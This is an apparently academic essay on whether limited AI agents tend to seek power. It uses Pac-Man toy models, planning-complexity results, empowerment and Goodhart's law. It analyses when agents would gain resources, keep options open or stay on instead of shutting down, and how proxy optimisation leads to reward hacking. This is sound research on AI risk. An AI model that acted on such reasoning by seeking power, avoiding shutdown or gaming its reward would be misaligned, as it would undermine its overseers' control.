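### Plans that never come to mind

An agent also has to think of a plan before choosing it. In Turner and Tadepalli's version of best-of-k choice, the agent draws its k options uniformly from everything available, so every option is equally likely to be considered. A real agent thinks of some plans much more readily than others, presumably starting with familiar or short ones.

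Suppose that only 1 per cent of the plans an agent thinks of involve gaining power. The agent draws k plans independently at random and takes the best. How often it chooses a power-gaining plan depends on how good those plans tend to be. The table gives three possibilities. In all three, the utility of an ordinary plan is a random number between 0 and 1.

| Plans considered | Power-gaining plans are no better than others | They give the agent the better of two results | They are always better than others |
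|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.8% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.0% | 63% |
| 500 | 1% | 2.0% | 99% |

If power-gaining plans are no better than others, each of the k plans is equally likely to be the best, so more search makes no difference. The number of outcomes that power would make possible doesn't matter either. Even if 99 per cent of reachable outcomes required power, this agent would choose one of them 1 per cent of the time, whereas an agent choosing uniformly among outcomes would do so 99 per cent of the time.

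Suppose 1% of plans involve seeking power, and these plans are always better than the rest. An agent that considers k plans at random and chooses the best will seek power if at least one of the k plans involves it, which has probability 1 − 0.99^k. A limited agent may therefore seek power rarely when it can consider only a few plans and almost always when it can consider several hundred, even if its goals stay the same.

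The column with no advantage fits the power Pac-Man has by staying alive. Survival makes more outcomes available, but a plan that ends with the apple is no better for a randomly chosen goal than a plan that ends with the ghost. The middle column fits an agent that keeps two options open and picks between them later. This raises the chance only if the agent can tell which result is better, and never above about 2 per cent. The column in which power always wins fits an agent with enough resources or control to do everything it could have done without them, and more.

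In many situations, none of the available options counts as giving an agent more power than the others, so the convergence of goals on power doesn't help to predict what the agent will do. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that predictions are more likely to succeed when agents have a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power.

However, an agent must also be able to gain that power and use it. Suppose an attempt to take control succeeds three times in ten and otherwise leaves the agent with nothing. If perfect success is worth 1, the attempt has an expected utility of at most .3. The best of ten ordinary plans is worth about .91 on average, so the agent will almost never make the attempt, even if it always thinks of doing so.

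The order of search can matter as well as its extent, even when the outcomes and utilities stay the same. Simon's satisficer, unlike the one in the theorem, stops at the first option that is good enough. If Pac-Man searches this way with a threshold of 3 and considers the ghost first, he dies whenever the ghost is worth 10 or 5, which is in four of the six variants. If he considers the ghost last, he always survives, because at least one fruit is good enough.

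Turner and Tadepalli accept that ability matters in this way. Their example is DQN, a learning algorithm that explores too poorly to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Rewarding items elsewhere in the game can't change this, because DQN never finds them, so it isn't retargetable away from the first room. But suppose an algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If it stays in the first room for a key, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and they attribute the safety of the trained agents of 2022 to those agents' inability to learn complex enough sequences of actions. Their position is therefore closer to Ngo's than one would expect from a theorem about random choosers.

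### How hard it is to plan well

Ngo's remark about infinite computation is an exaggeration if taken literally. A finite Markov decision process has only finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, and one of them is optimal. But finite problems can still be far too hard to solve.

If an agent always knows which state it is in, known algorithms find an optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the agent can observe only part of the state. It is then at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists generally expect PSPACE-complete problems to take more than polynomial time, though nobody has proved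 it.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that, in a partly observed world, even unlimited computation beforehand probably wouldn't let an agent act optimally if it had only polynomial time and memory while running. This gives some support to Ngo's comparison, because a complete cheat sheet for such a world may be too large to store or too slow to use.

Fully observed problems can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states, but Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995) point out in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that this assumes a description that lists the states one by one. People normally describe a situation by its features instead. A description with 300 on-off features is short, but it allows 2^300 possible states, or about 10^90. Mundhenk and colleagues (2000) report in *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* that for some very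 compact descriptions, an optimal policy provably cannot be computed in polynomial time.

Settling for a nearly optimal policy helps when the agent can observe everything and the states are listed. For a given discount factor and size of rewards, Feinberg and He (2020), in *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies*, gave polynomial limits on the work needed to get within a chosen distance of the optimum. Under partial observation, *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that polynomial-time algorithms are unlikely to guarantee a policy within any constant distance of the optimum. Searching only for policies small enough for the agent to use is also hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* proves that finding the best of them under partial observation is complete for NP^PP, a class that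 contains every problem in NP.

Two agents with the same goal and the same amount of computation could also end up with very different policies because they use different algorithms. Policy iteration, a standard algorithm, evaluates its current policy, switches to better actions wherever it finds them, and repeats. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the number of repetitions can grow exponentially with the number of states, even when the environment is deterministic and each state offers at most two actions. Other algorithms solve such problems in polynomial time.

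These results are good evidence against predicting a real agent's behaviour from the details of an optimal policy, but weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, because they concern the hardest cases of a general problem. An agent doesn't have to solve that general problem to notice that it can't fetch coffee after being switched off. The difficulty is more serious for means that pay off only after many further steps, such as acquiring a factory to build something that will be useful later.

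### What a short planning horizon does

Pursuing many of the usual instrumental goals lowers reward at first and raises it later. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead counts the whole loss but only part of the gain. Value iteration makes this effect easy to calculate because, when its value estimates start at zero, each round is equivalent to planning one step further ahead.

Littman and colleagues give an example in which an agent can either pay a large cost once or pay a cost of 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of .99, the single payment is about 98 and the small payments add up to 99, so paying once is better. But value iteration selects the small payments until it has planned about 460 steps ahead, because over fewer steps they add up to less than the single payment. An agent with a shorter horizon would therefore turn down an investment that a perfect planner would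 make.

A short horizon can reverse Pac-Man's tendency to survive. Suppose the ghost is one step away, each fruit is five steps away, each outcome pays its utility once on arrival, and discounting is too slight to matter. If Pac-Man plans four steps ahead and treats everything beyond that as worth 0, his plans never reach the fruit. He goes left into the ghost in the four of six variants where it is worth 10 or 5, and is indifferent in the other two. If he plans five steps ahead, he survives in four of the six.

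His behaviour at the shorter horizon depends heavily on the value he gives to what lies beyond it. If he assumed that everything there was worth 20, he would go right in all six variants. He would do so because of this initial guess and not because of anything he knew about the options, though he would seem to be keeping them open.

### Does the tendency appear after a finite time?

Turner and Tadepalli's conjecture about procedures that converge to a retargetable rule would close much of the gap between ideal and limited agents. Let p_t be the choice probabilities after t rounds of computation, and suppose that for every setting θ they converge to those of a final rule p. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that if p favours the larger set of outcomes in the n-fold sense, then under "rather mild conditions" there is a time T after which every p_t does too. The effect of random starting values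 should also wear off eventually.

For a single orbit without ties, this is easy to prove. For each member of the orbit, the final rule strictly favours one side, so the approximation must favour the same side from some time on. Because the orbit has finitely many members, there is a latest such time, and from then on the approximation favours the same side as the final rule for every member.

The argument can fail when the final rule produces ties. The theorem's satisficing Pac-Man with a threshold of 3 favours survival in two variants and is tied in the other four. Suppose that a Pac-Man with t rounds to think takes the nearest outcome, the ghost, with probability 1/t if it is good enough, and otherwise behaves like that satisficer. His chance of dying in the four tied variants is .5 + .5/t, which approaches .5 as t grows but is always above it. After any finite time, he therefore favours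 death in four variants and survival in two, even though the final rule never favours death. Any conditions that make the conjecture true must exclude such cases.

When two options are very close in value, there may also be no upper limit on how many rounds value iteration needs to find the better one. Feinberg and Huang (2013), in *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming*, describe an agent that can either move to a state that pays 1 at every step forever or take a single payment and enter a dead end that pays nothing more. With a discount factor of .9, the steady income is worth 9. Suppose the single payment is 9 × (1 − e^(−M)), which is just under 9 when M is large. After j rounds, value iteration has counted only a fraction 1 − .9^j of the steady income's value, so it prefers the dead end until .9^j has fallen to e^(−M). That takes about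 95 rounds when M is 10 and about 950 when M is 100, and the number grows without limit as M increases.

One slow case isn't enough to reverse a tendency that holds across most of an orbit, but a version of Pac-Man based on Feinberg and Huang's example shows that a whole orbit can be slow. In this version, death gives its utility at once, while each fruit gives its utility as a constant reward each round, with the same discount factor. After t rounds, Pac-Man has counted 1 − .9^t of each fruit's utility. If the utilities are 10, 9.99 and 0, then after 50 rounds the best fruit seems to be worth 9.95, so he prefers a ghost worth 9.99 and dies in four of the six variants. After 66 rounds he has corrected the mistake and survives in four. But the correction takes longer if the middle utility is closer to 10, so no single T works for every orbit.

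Such close calls may be rare. If each of the three utilities is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the tendency to survive is reversed in 58 per cent of orbits after 10 rounds, 23 per cent after 20 and 1 per cent after 50. In this example, a weaker conjecture is true, that the tendency appears in nearly all orbits if the agent plans for long enough, but it appears in fewer than half if the agent is limited to ten rounds.

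All of this assumes a procedure that approaches a retargetable rule. Value iteration does so when it can keep a separate estimate for every state and the best option isn't tied. In the exchange with Ngo, Turner pointed out that people often train agents with algorithms that are proven to converge to an optimal policy, but acknowledged that the proofs cover algorithms that store their estimates in tables, which nobody uses for serious tasks. Ngo replied that almost none of these guarantees apply to methods such as neural networks, which estimate values for states they haven't visited. For agents trained that way, even a proof of the conjecture wouldn't show that more training eventually produces the tendency.

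## The case that limits give agents more reason to keep options open

An agent that knows exactly what it wants and how the world works can pick the best outcome today, and it would lose nothing if its other options disappeared. Real agents often have to commit before they know what is best, and they make mistakes while pursuing what they choose. Spare options, money and time help with both problems, so an agent's limits may give it reasons for instrumental convergence that a perfect agent doesn't have.

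### Choosing before the facts are in

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, examined people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Someone with a preference for flexibility considers a menu at least as good as any menu contained in it. She may also prefer two menus combined to either one alone, which would be odd if she already knew what she would choose. Kreps proved that such a person ranks menus as if she were unsure what she will want but expected to find out before choosing an item. He also assumed that options which add nothing to a menu still add nothing when the menu grows.

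The advantage of a larger menu follows from a simple inequality. Let U₁, …, Uₙ be the utilities of the options, which the agent doesn't know when it picks the menu but will know when it picks an option. Then

average of max(U₁, …, Uₙ) ≥ max(average of U₁, …, average of Uₙ).

The left side is what the agent expects to get by waiting, and the right side is what it expects to get by committing now to the most promising option. Whatever the utilities turn out to be, the best option is at least as good as any option chosen in advance, so it is at least as good on average. Suppose one of Pac-Man's two fruits is ripe and worth 10, the other is rotten and worth 0, and he has no idea which is ripe. If he commits to one now, he can expect 5. If he takes a corridor that leads to both and can see which is ripe when he gets there, he is sure to get 10.

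This makes POWER relevant to the agent's own decision. Turner and colleagues averaged over reward functions because an observer may not know which one an agent has. An agent that learns its rewards only after its next move has the same uncertainty. In their counterexample, most optimal agents went northeast, but an agent that had to move before learning its rewards should go north, to the state with more POWER, if the two states themselves give the same reward on average.

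Too little computation can have the same effect as too little information. A chess player who hasn't had time to work out which of two attacks is stronger may do well to make a move that prepares both, then keep comparing them during her opponent's turn.

However, keeping options open helps only if the agent learns enough before choosing to tell them apart. The agent also has to realise that it might change its mind. Economists have extended Kreps's framework to agents that overlook some of what they might later want, and to agents that would rather commit in advance than leave the choice open. An agent that is uncertain about its own goal may even have reason to defer to someone who knows better.

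### Resources as a margin for error

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy gave a different argument in a discussion of Turner's work. She suggested that gaining power is more robust to changes in circumstances, and to errors in an agent's model of the world, than a more direct route to the agent's goal. For example, a traveller who keeps some cash instead of spending it all on a train ticket can take a taxi if the train doesn't run.

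A simple calculation shows when this helps. Suppose the direct route to a goal takes ten steps, and one mistake ruins the attempt. The agent can instead spend five steps first earning money to pay for a second attempt if the first fails, but a mistake during those five steps means it never reaches the goal. The table gives the agent's chance of reaching its goal with each plan.

| Chance of getting each step right | Direct route | Earning money first |
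|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| .99 | .904 | .942 |
| .95 | .599 | .649 |
| .9 | .349 | .340 |
| .8 | .107 | .067 |

An agent that makes occasional mistakes has a reason to acquire resources that a perfect agent or a very error-prone one lacks. The perfect agent doesn't need the money, and shouldn't earn it if doing so has any downside. An agent that gets 95 or 99 per cent of its steps right should earn it. An agent that gets fewer than about 91 per cent right should go straight for the goal, because it is too likely to fail while earning the money.

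The calculation assumes that the agent's mistakes are independent of each other. If the first attempt failed because the agent had a false belief, the second will fail for the same reason unless the agent has learnt from the first or can use the money to try something else.

### Why a long menu looks better than it is

An agent's errors can also make it overrate a large set of options. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if her estimates are right on average, because she is likely to have overestimated that option. In the paper's simplest example (reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*), three options are all worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate looks worth 0.85 on average.

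Smith and Winkler were writing about decision analysis, but the same thing can happen to any agent choosing between a large menu and a small one. Suppose one door leads to ten options, each worth .50, and another leads to a single option that the agent knows is worth .60. The agent estimates the value of each of the ten with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is .10. The best of the ten then looks worth about .654 on average, and about 82 per cent of the time at least one looks better than .60. Whenever that happens, the agent chooses the door with ten options, as if it valued having options, and ends up with .50 instead of .60.

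Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what the agent already knew about options of that kind. This pulls extreme estimates back towards the average. An agent that knew that the ten options were equally good would ignore the differences between its estimates and take the option worth .60.

Suppose instead that the true values of the ten options also vary, with a normal distribution around .50 and a standard deviation of .10. The right adjustment now halves each estimate's distance from .50. The highest of the ten estimates averages about .718 before the adjustment and .609 after it, and .609 is also what the agent will get on average by choosing that option. The adjustment therefore removes the overestimate but leaves the real advantage of having ten options to choose from, which here is just enough to beat .60.

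The curse can also make a shorter menu look better than a longer one. If an agent is choosing among three options each worth .50 and its errors about them have a standard deviation of .30, the best of the three looks worth about .754, more than the best of ten did when the errors were smaller. The curse leads agents to prefer whatever they understand badly, which may well be a short menu. It also causes less disappointment when the true values of the options lie further apart, a pattern that still held after Smith and Winkler corrected their figures in 2007.

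### Computation and time as things to acquire

Bostrom included better reasoning among the means that agents converge on. An agent with unlimited free computation has no use for more of it, so to that extent this part of the thesis applies only to limited agents.

How much an agent gains from more computing power or time depends on how limited it is. If it takes the best of k random plans, with utilities distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, it gets k/(k + 1) on average. Considering a second plan adds .167 to that average, while going from 100 plans to 200 adds only .005. An agent that has time to consider very few plans therefore has the most to gain from a faster computer or an extra hour. The extra hour is useful only if the agent is still running and hasn't yet done anything irreversible, so a shortage of time also gives it a reason to survive and to put off final commitments.

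But more computation helps the agent only up to a point. If examining each plan takes .01 off its score, it should stop after nine, even if it could examine a thousand, because the tenth would add only about .009 on average. On harder problems, where good plans are rarer, it may be worth searching for much longer.

### Counting options instead of planning

A limited agent also needs a way to judge situations whose consequences it can't work out. The Pac-Man that planned four steps ahead and treated everything beyond that as worthless often walked into the ghost. A large enough bonus for positions that leave many moves open would have kept it away from the ghost. In the same discussion as Kosoy's remark, Turner distinguished between an agent that gives little weight to distant rewards and one that cares about them but can work out what to do only near its present state. He agreed that gaining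 power is a good rule of thumb for the second kind of agent.

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a general measure of this kind. They pointed out that players of the board game Othello improved greatly once they discovered "mobility", the number of moves available to a player. All else being equal, a player with more moves is better off on average, so she can aim for mobility without calculating how the game will end. Klyubin and colleagues thought that sugar for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person are valuable for similar reasons.

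Their measure, empowerment, is the largest amount of information that an agent could send through the world to its own sensors by choosing its actions:

empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing n actions, of I(the n actions; what the agent senses afterwards).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much you could tell about the actions from the sensor reading. If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about. With logarithms to base 2, a dead end has an empowerment of 0 bits, a fork with two distinguishable outcomes has 1 bit, and a junction with eight has 3 bits. Control that the agent can't perceive doesn't count, so being able to make a particular neuron fire adds nothing to your empowerment if only a neurosurgeon can detect the result.

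Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), whose introduction to the subject is also called *Empowerment*, explain why such a measure might suit a limited agent. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, but they don't decide this by imagining many possible lives with and without one. An animal that touches fire moves away because it feels pain, not because it has calculated its risk of death. Empowerment could similarly signal that a situation will probably turn out well. To measure it, an agent needs to know what it can do from where it is, but it doesn't need to know the goal.

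If evolution or a programmer gives an agent this sort of motivation, the agent will seek options for their own sake. The options are a means only to whatever the motivation evolved or was designed to achieve. An observer might not notice the difference until the agent had to give up its options to achieve something. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek a goal that lies in a state with little empowerment. They also present the claim that empowerment helps with a wide range of goals as a hypothesis.

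Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, have since proved a limited version of it. Their agent has a repertoire of skills, which are ways of behaving that it has already learnt. It then receives a random reward function and uses whichever skill suits it best. The reward for each state comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and, in the simplest case, a variance equal to the number of states. Ji and colleagues prove that

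average reward from the best skill ≥ I/(c√(2π)), where c is about 0.8

and I is the information that the choice of skill gives about the agent's future state. For a patient agent in a world with only two places, either of which it can choose to stay in, this guarantees an average of about .34. The true average is about .80.

In one of their simulations, the agent starts in a hallway with a key at the far end that opens more of the map. An agent that maximises empowerment fetches the key and then goes to the middle of the new area. It acquires a tool and a central position without any further goal.

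Ji and colleagues also show the limits of the connection between empowerment and reward. Their result only sets a minimum for reward, so a state with more empowerment may still be worse. They compare a state from which the agent can reliably reach either of two destinations with one from which it can aim for any of three but may land in the wrong one. The first has more empowerment, but the second gives a higher average reward. If positions vary continuously, an agent may have any number of distinguishable skills that all take it to almost the same spot, so rewards that vary smoothly with position will hardly differ between them. If rewards depend mainly on things the agent can't control, controlling everything else won't help much.

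Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make a bolder claim about AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and every possible sequence of actions. No computer could run it. A more practical relative, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through all of them, and earlier work had proved that under suitable assumptions its performance approaches AIXI's. Hayashi and Takahashi rewrite one of the terms in a version of Self-AIXI to obtain

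variational empowerment = empowerment − the gap between the optimal policy and the agent's current mixture of policies.

As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero and variational empowerment reaches its maximum. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that such an agent seeks power for its own sake as well as for reward. But the gap can close without the agent moving to a state with more empowerment. If the agent's best policy leads to a dead end, the gap can still close there, and variational empowerment then reaches a maximum of zero. The equation therefore doesn't establish their conclusion. Hayashi and Takahashi also describe their results as mainly conceptual and assume unbounded computation and memory, so the paper provides little evidence about limited agents.

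### A few things that much else depends on

In a review of Turner's early account of the theorem, the AI researcher John Wentworth attributed convergence to the world rather than the agent. He complained that a Markov decision process treats each state of the world as a single object without parts. He argued that an agent can control many things close to it, but only a few of them affect anything far away. In a real-time strategy game, for example, players can build, move or destroy almost anything given enough time, but this uses up resources. Over a long game, what players can achieve depends mainly on a few resource counts, so players with very different plans for the distant future will compete for the same resources.

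If Wentworth is right, convergence may not require an agent to choose well. Suppose every building in the game costs gold. A crude learner that repeats what worked last time should end up collecting gold whichever building its trainers reward, as long as it occasionally builds one. It doesn't need to understand that gold is useful for other goals too.

Turner welcomed the proposal but pointed out that some agents don't care about anything far away. An agent that assigns the same utility to everything has no reason to control anything, and Pac-Man doesn't need control of the whole maze to eat a cherry beside him. Wentworth's argument also isn't a theorem. He expected a worked-out version to agree with POWER and to explain which features of the world make convergence likely. For crude agents, much would depend on how easily they can discover the few things that matter, since a learner that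 never completes a building will never find out that it needs gold.

### What large menus cost

Evaluating more options takes more work, which counts against each of these reasons to want them. In a maze that Salge and colleagues use as an example, the agent can move in four directions or stay put, so there are 5ⁿ sequences of n actions. That is 25 for two actions and nearly ten million for ten. An agent that tried to calculate its empowerment by checking every sequence would soon run out of time, so a limited agent would have to use a measure that takes less computation, such as the Othello player's count of available moves.

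The effort of evaluating an extra option can cancel out the gain from having it. A perfect judge gained .167 on average by going to the fork instead of the dead end. If comparing the fork's two outcomes lowers the agent's payoff by .2, the agent should not compare them, and then it has no reason to prefer the fork.

Extra options do harm when they make the good ones harder to find. Suppose an agent has five options worth 1 and then acquires 95 that are worth 0. It has time to examine only five of the hundred, and it can't tell which are good without examining them. It was sure to get 1 before, but now it has only a 23 per cent chance of finding a good option, so it would do better to give up the 95 new options or never acquire them. If it remembers which five it had before, though, it can ignore the rest and lose nothing.

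## How an error in the objective changes the pursuit of power

An agent that compares its options well can still be wrong about what they are worth. How this affects its pursuit of power depends partly on whether it allows for the possibility. An agent that takes its utilities for granted pursues them the same way whether they are right or wrong. An agent that knows it may have misunderstood its objective has a reason to let someone else check its plans, and perhaps to let them switch it off.

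### How large an error must be to change a choice

Take an agent that doesn't notice its error, and suppose it misjudges the utility of each outcome by at most e. It can then prefer the wrong one of two outcomes only if their true utilities are less than 2e apart. At worst, it underrates the better outcome by e and overrates the other by e, so the gap it sees is 2e smaller than the real one. If u is the true utility and û is the agent's estimate, then

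û(x) − û(y) ≥ u(x) − u(y) − 2e,

which is above zero whenever x is truly better than y by more than 2e.

Suppose staying on is worth .70 and shutting down is worth .60. If e is .04, the agent's estimates could be as close as .66 and .64, but it still stays on. If e is .06, the estimates could be .64 and .66, and the agent might shut down. It will shut down only if it underestimates the value of staying on and overestimates the value of shutting down, with both errors nearly as large as they can be.

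The rule also holds for plans with uncertain results, because an expected utility is an average, and averaging can't make the errors larger than e. If an error does change the agent's choice, the agent gives up less than 2e of true utility. (Comparable bounds exist for agents that can modify themselves while acting on a misaligned utility function.)

Small errors in the reward can add up over a long plan. If the agent misjudges the reward at every step by up to .001, its estimate of a plan's total can be wrong by .02 after 20 steps and by .1 after 100. With a discount factor of γ, the total error can reach 1/(1 − γ) times the error per step, which is 100 times when γ is .99.

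Whether the growing error changes the agent's choice depends on how the better plan gains its advantage. If the plan gains the same amount at every step, its advantage grows in proportion to the error. But if it gains its advantage only once, the error can exceed it. Suppose shutting down now would save 0.10 in repairs, and staying on would bring no real benefit. An agent that overrates each further step of being on by 0.002 will shut down if it plans fewer than 50 steps ahead and stay on if it plans more than 50.

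Errors that vary at random partly cancel out. If the errors at each step are independent, with a standard deviation of .001, their total after 100 steps has a standard deviation of only .01. However, an agent that compares many plans tends to pick one whose errors make it look better than it is, for the reason Smith and Winkler gave, so the agent can't rely on those errors cancelling out.

### What error does to a whole population of goals

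The margin rule applies to one agent with one goal. Across many agents with different goals, errors may change what individual agents do without changing how many pursue power.

Suppose Pac-Man can either die by meeting a ghost or eat one of two fruits, and his goal gives these three outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An independent error, drawn from the same distribution each time, shifts each utility, and Pac-Man then brings about whichever outcome seems best. If death was originally his best outcome, any change in his choice leads to survival. If a fruit was best, his choice changes equally often, but averaged over the six possible orders, only half of these changes lead to the ghost, and the rest lead to the other fruit. A goal that favours death is therefore exactly twice as likely to turn into one that favours survival as the reverse, however large the error is.

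The table gives the figures for errors with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Independent errors of this kind produce the same probabilities as Boltzmann-rational choice, with the distribution's scale as the temperature.

| Scale of the error | Pac-Man survives although death is truly best | Pac-Man dies although a fruit is truly best |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | .007 | .003 |
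| 10 | .494 | .247 |
| 100 | .650 | .325 |
| Without limit | .667 | .333 |

The last row is the same as random choice in Turner and Tadepalli. Twice as many goals favour survival, but each is only half as likely to turn, so average survival over the six variants stays at 2/3, as it did with noisy choice.

Designers don't choose goals evenly from an orbit, though. Suppose they give 100 robots goals for which shutdown is the best outcome, so that power is useless to them. If the errors are very large, about 67 of the robots will end up with goals that require staying on. If all 100 had started with goals that require staying on, only about 33 would end up preferring shutdown. With a hundred fruits instead of two, the figures would be 99 and 1. Errors are therefore more likely to undo a designer's choice of a goal that makes power useless than to remove the general tendency to pursue power.

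This illustration assumes that there is only one way to be shut down, that the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every outcome, and that the agent can bring about whatever it prefers. If shutdown were a large set of states that the agent valued differently, as in Thorstad's Dreamland, the erosion would go in the opposite direction. Real errors may also favour particular outcomes. Designers may get the utility of shutdown about right and make their mistakes elsewhere if they test shutdown thoroughly, or leave its utility to chance if they never test it.

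Errors are also less likely to change an agent's choice when the intended option is worth much more than the alternatives. If the ghost were worth 100 instead of 10, errors with a scale of 10 would lead Pac-Man to survive about once in 8,000 times. But a robot that values shutdown so highly won't do much work. How far real goals are likely to be from the intended ones is a separate question. Thorstad treats misalignment as a matter of degree.

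### Where the errors in a trained system come from

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025, revised 2026) give a longer argument that connects errors in the objective to a loss of human control. They first dispute an assumption they think is common in machine learning, that training produces a system that satisfies its training objective. They argue that this almost never happens, even if the objective is exactly right.

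Let L be the loss that the designers want to minimise across all the situations the system will meet after training. Maier and colleagues compare the trained system's loss with the lowest loss that any function could achieve, and split the difference into three parts:

- Approximation error is the extra loss of the best system that the chosen design can represent. A small network can't represent every function.
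- Estimation error is the further loss from picking the system that does best on the training data, which is only a finite and perhaps biased sample of what the system will meet.
- Optimisation error is the difference between that system and the one that training actually produces, because training stops before finding the best fit.

They write that none of the three parts can be negative, so a single non-zero part is enough to refute the assumption. But optimisation error can be negative. The system that fits the training data best may have learnt quirks of that data, and stopping training earlier can produce a system that does better in the world. Suppose the lowest possible loss in the world is 0, the best representable system has a loss of .05, the system that best fits the training data has .12, and the system that training produces has .09. The three parts are then .05, .07 and −.03,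 the last of which is the optimisation error. The total can't be negative, so their broader point that trained systems fall short still holds.

Falling short of an objective is also different from pursuing another one. A chess program that sometimes blunders still has winning as its objective. Maier and colleagues partly recognise this difference, noting that approximation and optimisation errors leave the learning objective unchanged, while a finite sample alters it. In their example, a system learns to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them, because the two nearly always appeared together in training. An agent trained on such data could similarly come to value the wrong thing.

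Another source of error is misspecification, which would remain even if training were perfect. Designers have to write down a measurable objective, but what they want is vague, depends on context and differs from person to person. Maier and colleagues conclude that some gap between the two is inevitable. This is plausible, but by the margin rule a gap matters only if it is large enough to change what the system does. To argue that it will be, they turn to Goodhart's law, which says that a proxy tends to diverge from what it stands for when it is optimised hard.

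### When optimising a proxy becomes harmful

Random errors in an agent's utilities are as likely to make a bad outcome look worse as to make it look better. But an agent that searches for the highest score will find the places where the score is too high. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines the proxy gap as the difference between the true objective and the proxy for a given output. It defines reward hacking as optimisation shifting a system towards outputs that score well on the proxy and worse on the true objective.

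A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen with a proxy that is right most of the time. A system has three possible outputs:

| Output | How often the system produces it | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | .9 | .62 |
| Second | 49% | .6 | .48 |
| Third | 2% | .4 | .64 |

The proxy correctly ranks the first output above the second, and these two make up 98 per cent of what the system produces. But it gives the third output, which is the worst of the three, the highest score by a margin of .02, so a perfect optimiser of the proxy always chooses the third.

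An agent that draws only a few outputs and takes the one with the highest score can serve its designers better than one that searches thoroughly using the same faulty proxy. The average acceptability is .743 with one draw and rises to .844 with four, because the agent usually draws the first output and rarely the third. It falls to .734 by 20 draws and to .466 by 100.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the proxy as the true goal plus an error and keep only the options with the highest proxy scores. Whether becoming more selective eventually does harm in general depends on how the errors are distributed, especially in the tails, where what matters is how quickly the probability falls as values become more extreme. Height has a light tail, so nobody is ten times as tall as average, whereas wealth has a heavy tail, so a few people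 are thousands of times richer than average.

If the proxy's error has a heavy tail and the goal doesn't, an extremely high proxy score is usually due to an extreme error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that, even with a correlation of .99 between proxy and goal, selecting more strictly than the top 14 per cent may then be counterproductive. If the error and the goal are both normally distributed, the proxy's connection with the goal weakens extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. By their rough rule, the same correlation would be good enough for picking the best one in 50 billion.

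Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's judgements scores the language model's answers. Trainers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from the original model, hoping to stay where the scores are reliable. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty may fail if the errors in the scores have a heavy tail. A model can give its usual answers nearly all the time and very occasionally produce one with an enormous score, so that its average score rises without limit while the penalty stays close to zero and the answers get no better on average. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

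Maier and colleagues conclude from this literature that harmful optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They argue that avoiding harm requires errors to have a thinner tail than the goal, which is unlikely because errors can grow in any of the many respects the proxy leaves out.

The results don't support such a strict requirement. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, so the error has the thicker tail. As optimisation continues, the goal rises and then levels off, so further optimisation is useless but harmless. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that accepts anything scoring above a threshold. They show that, under their conditions, heavy-tailed independent errors return the goal to its original average as the threshold rises, so the gains disappear but the result is no worse than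 before optimisation.

To make things worse than that, the error has to depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the most erratic scores, and there the average value of the goal falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, looked at dependence more generally. For a normally distributed goal and error, they found that when the proxy is above a high threshold m, the goal averages about

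(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m,

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. If a is 1, b is .25 and c is 0, the goal rises by .8 for each extra unit of the proxy. They call this benign because the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the proxy, among the options above the threshold, falls to zero.

The other example is an exception to the rule that heavier tails are worse. The goal has an exponential distribution, and the error tends to be large when the goal is small. As the proxy rises, the goal falls towards zero, its lowest possible value, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. So to tell how harmful optimisation will be, you need to know how the errors are related to the goal as well as how thick their tail is.

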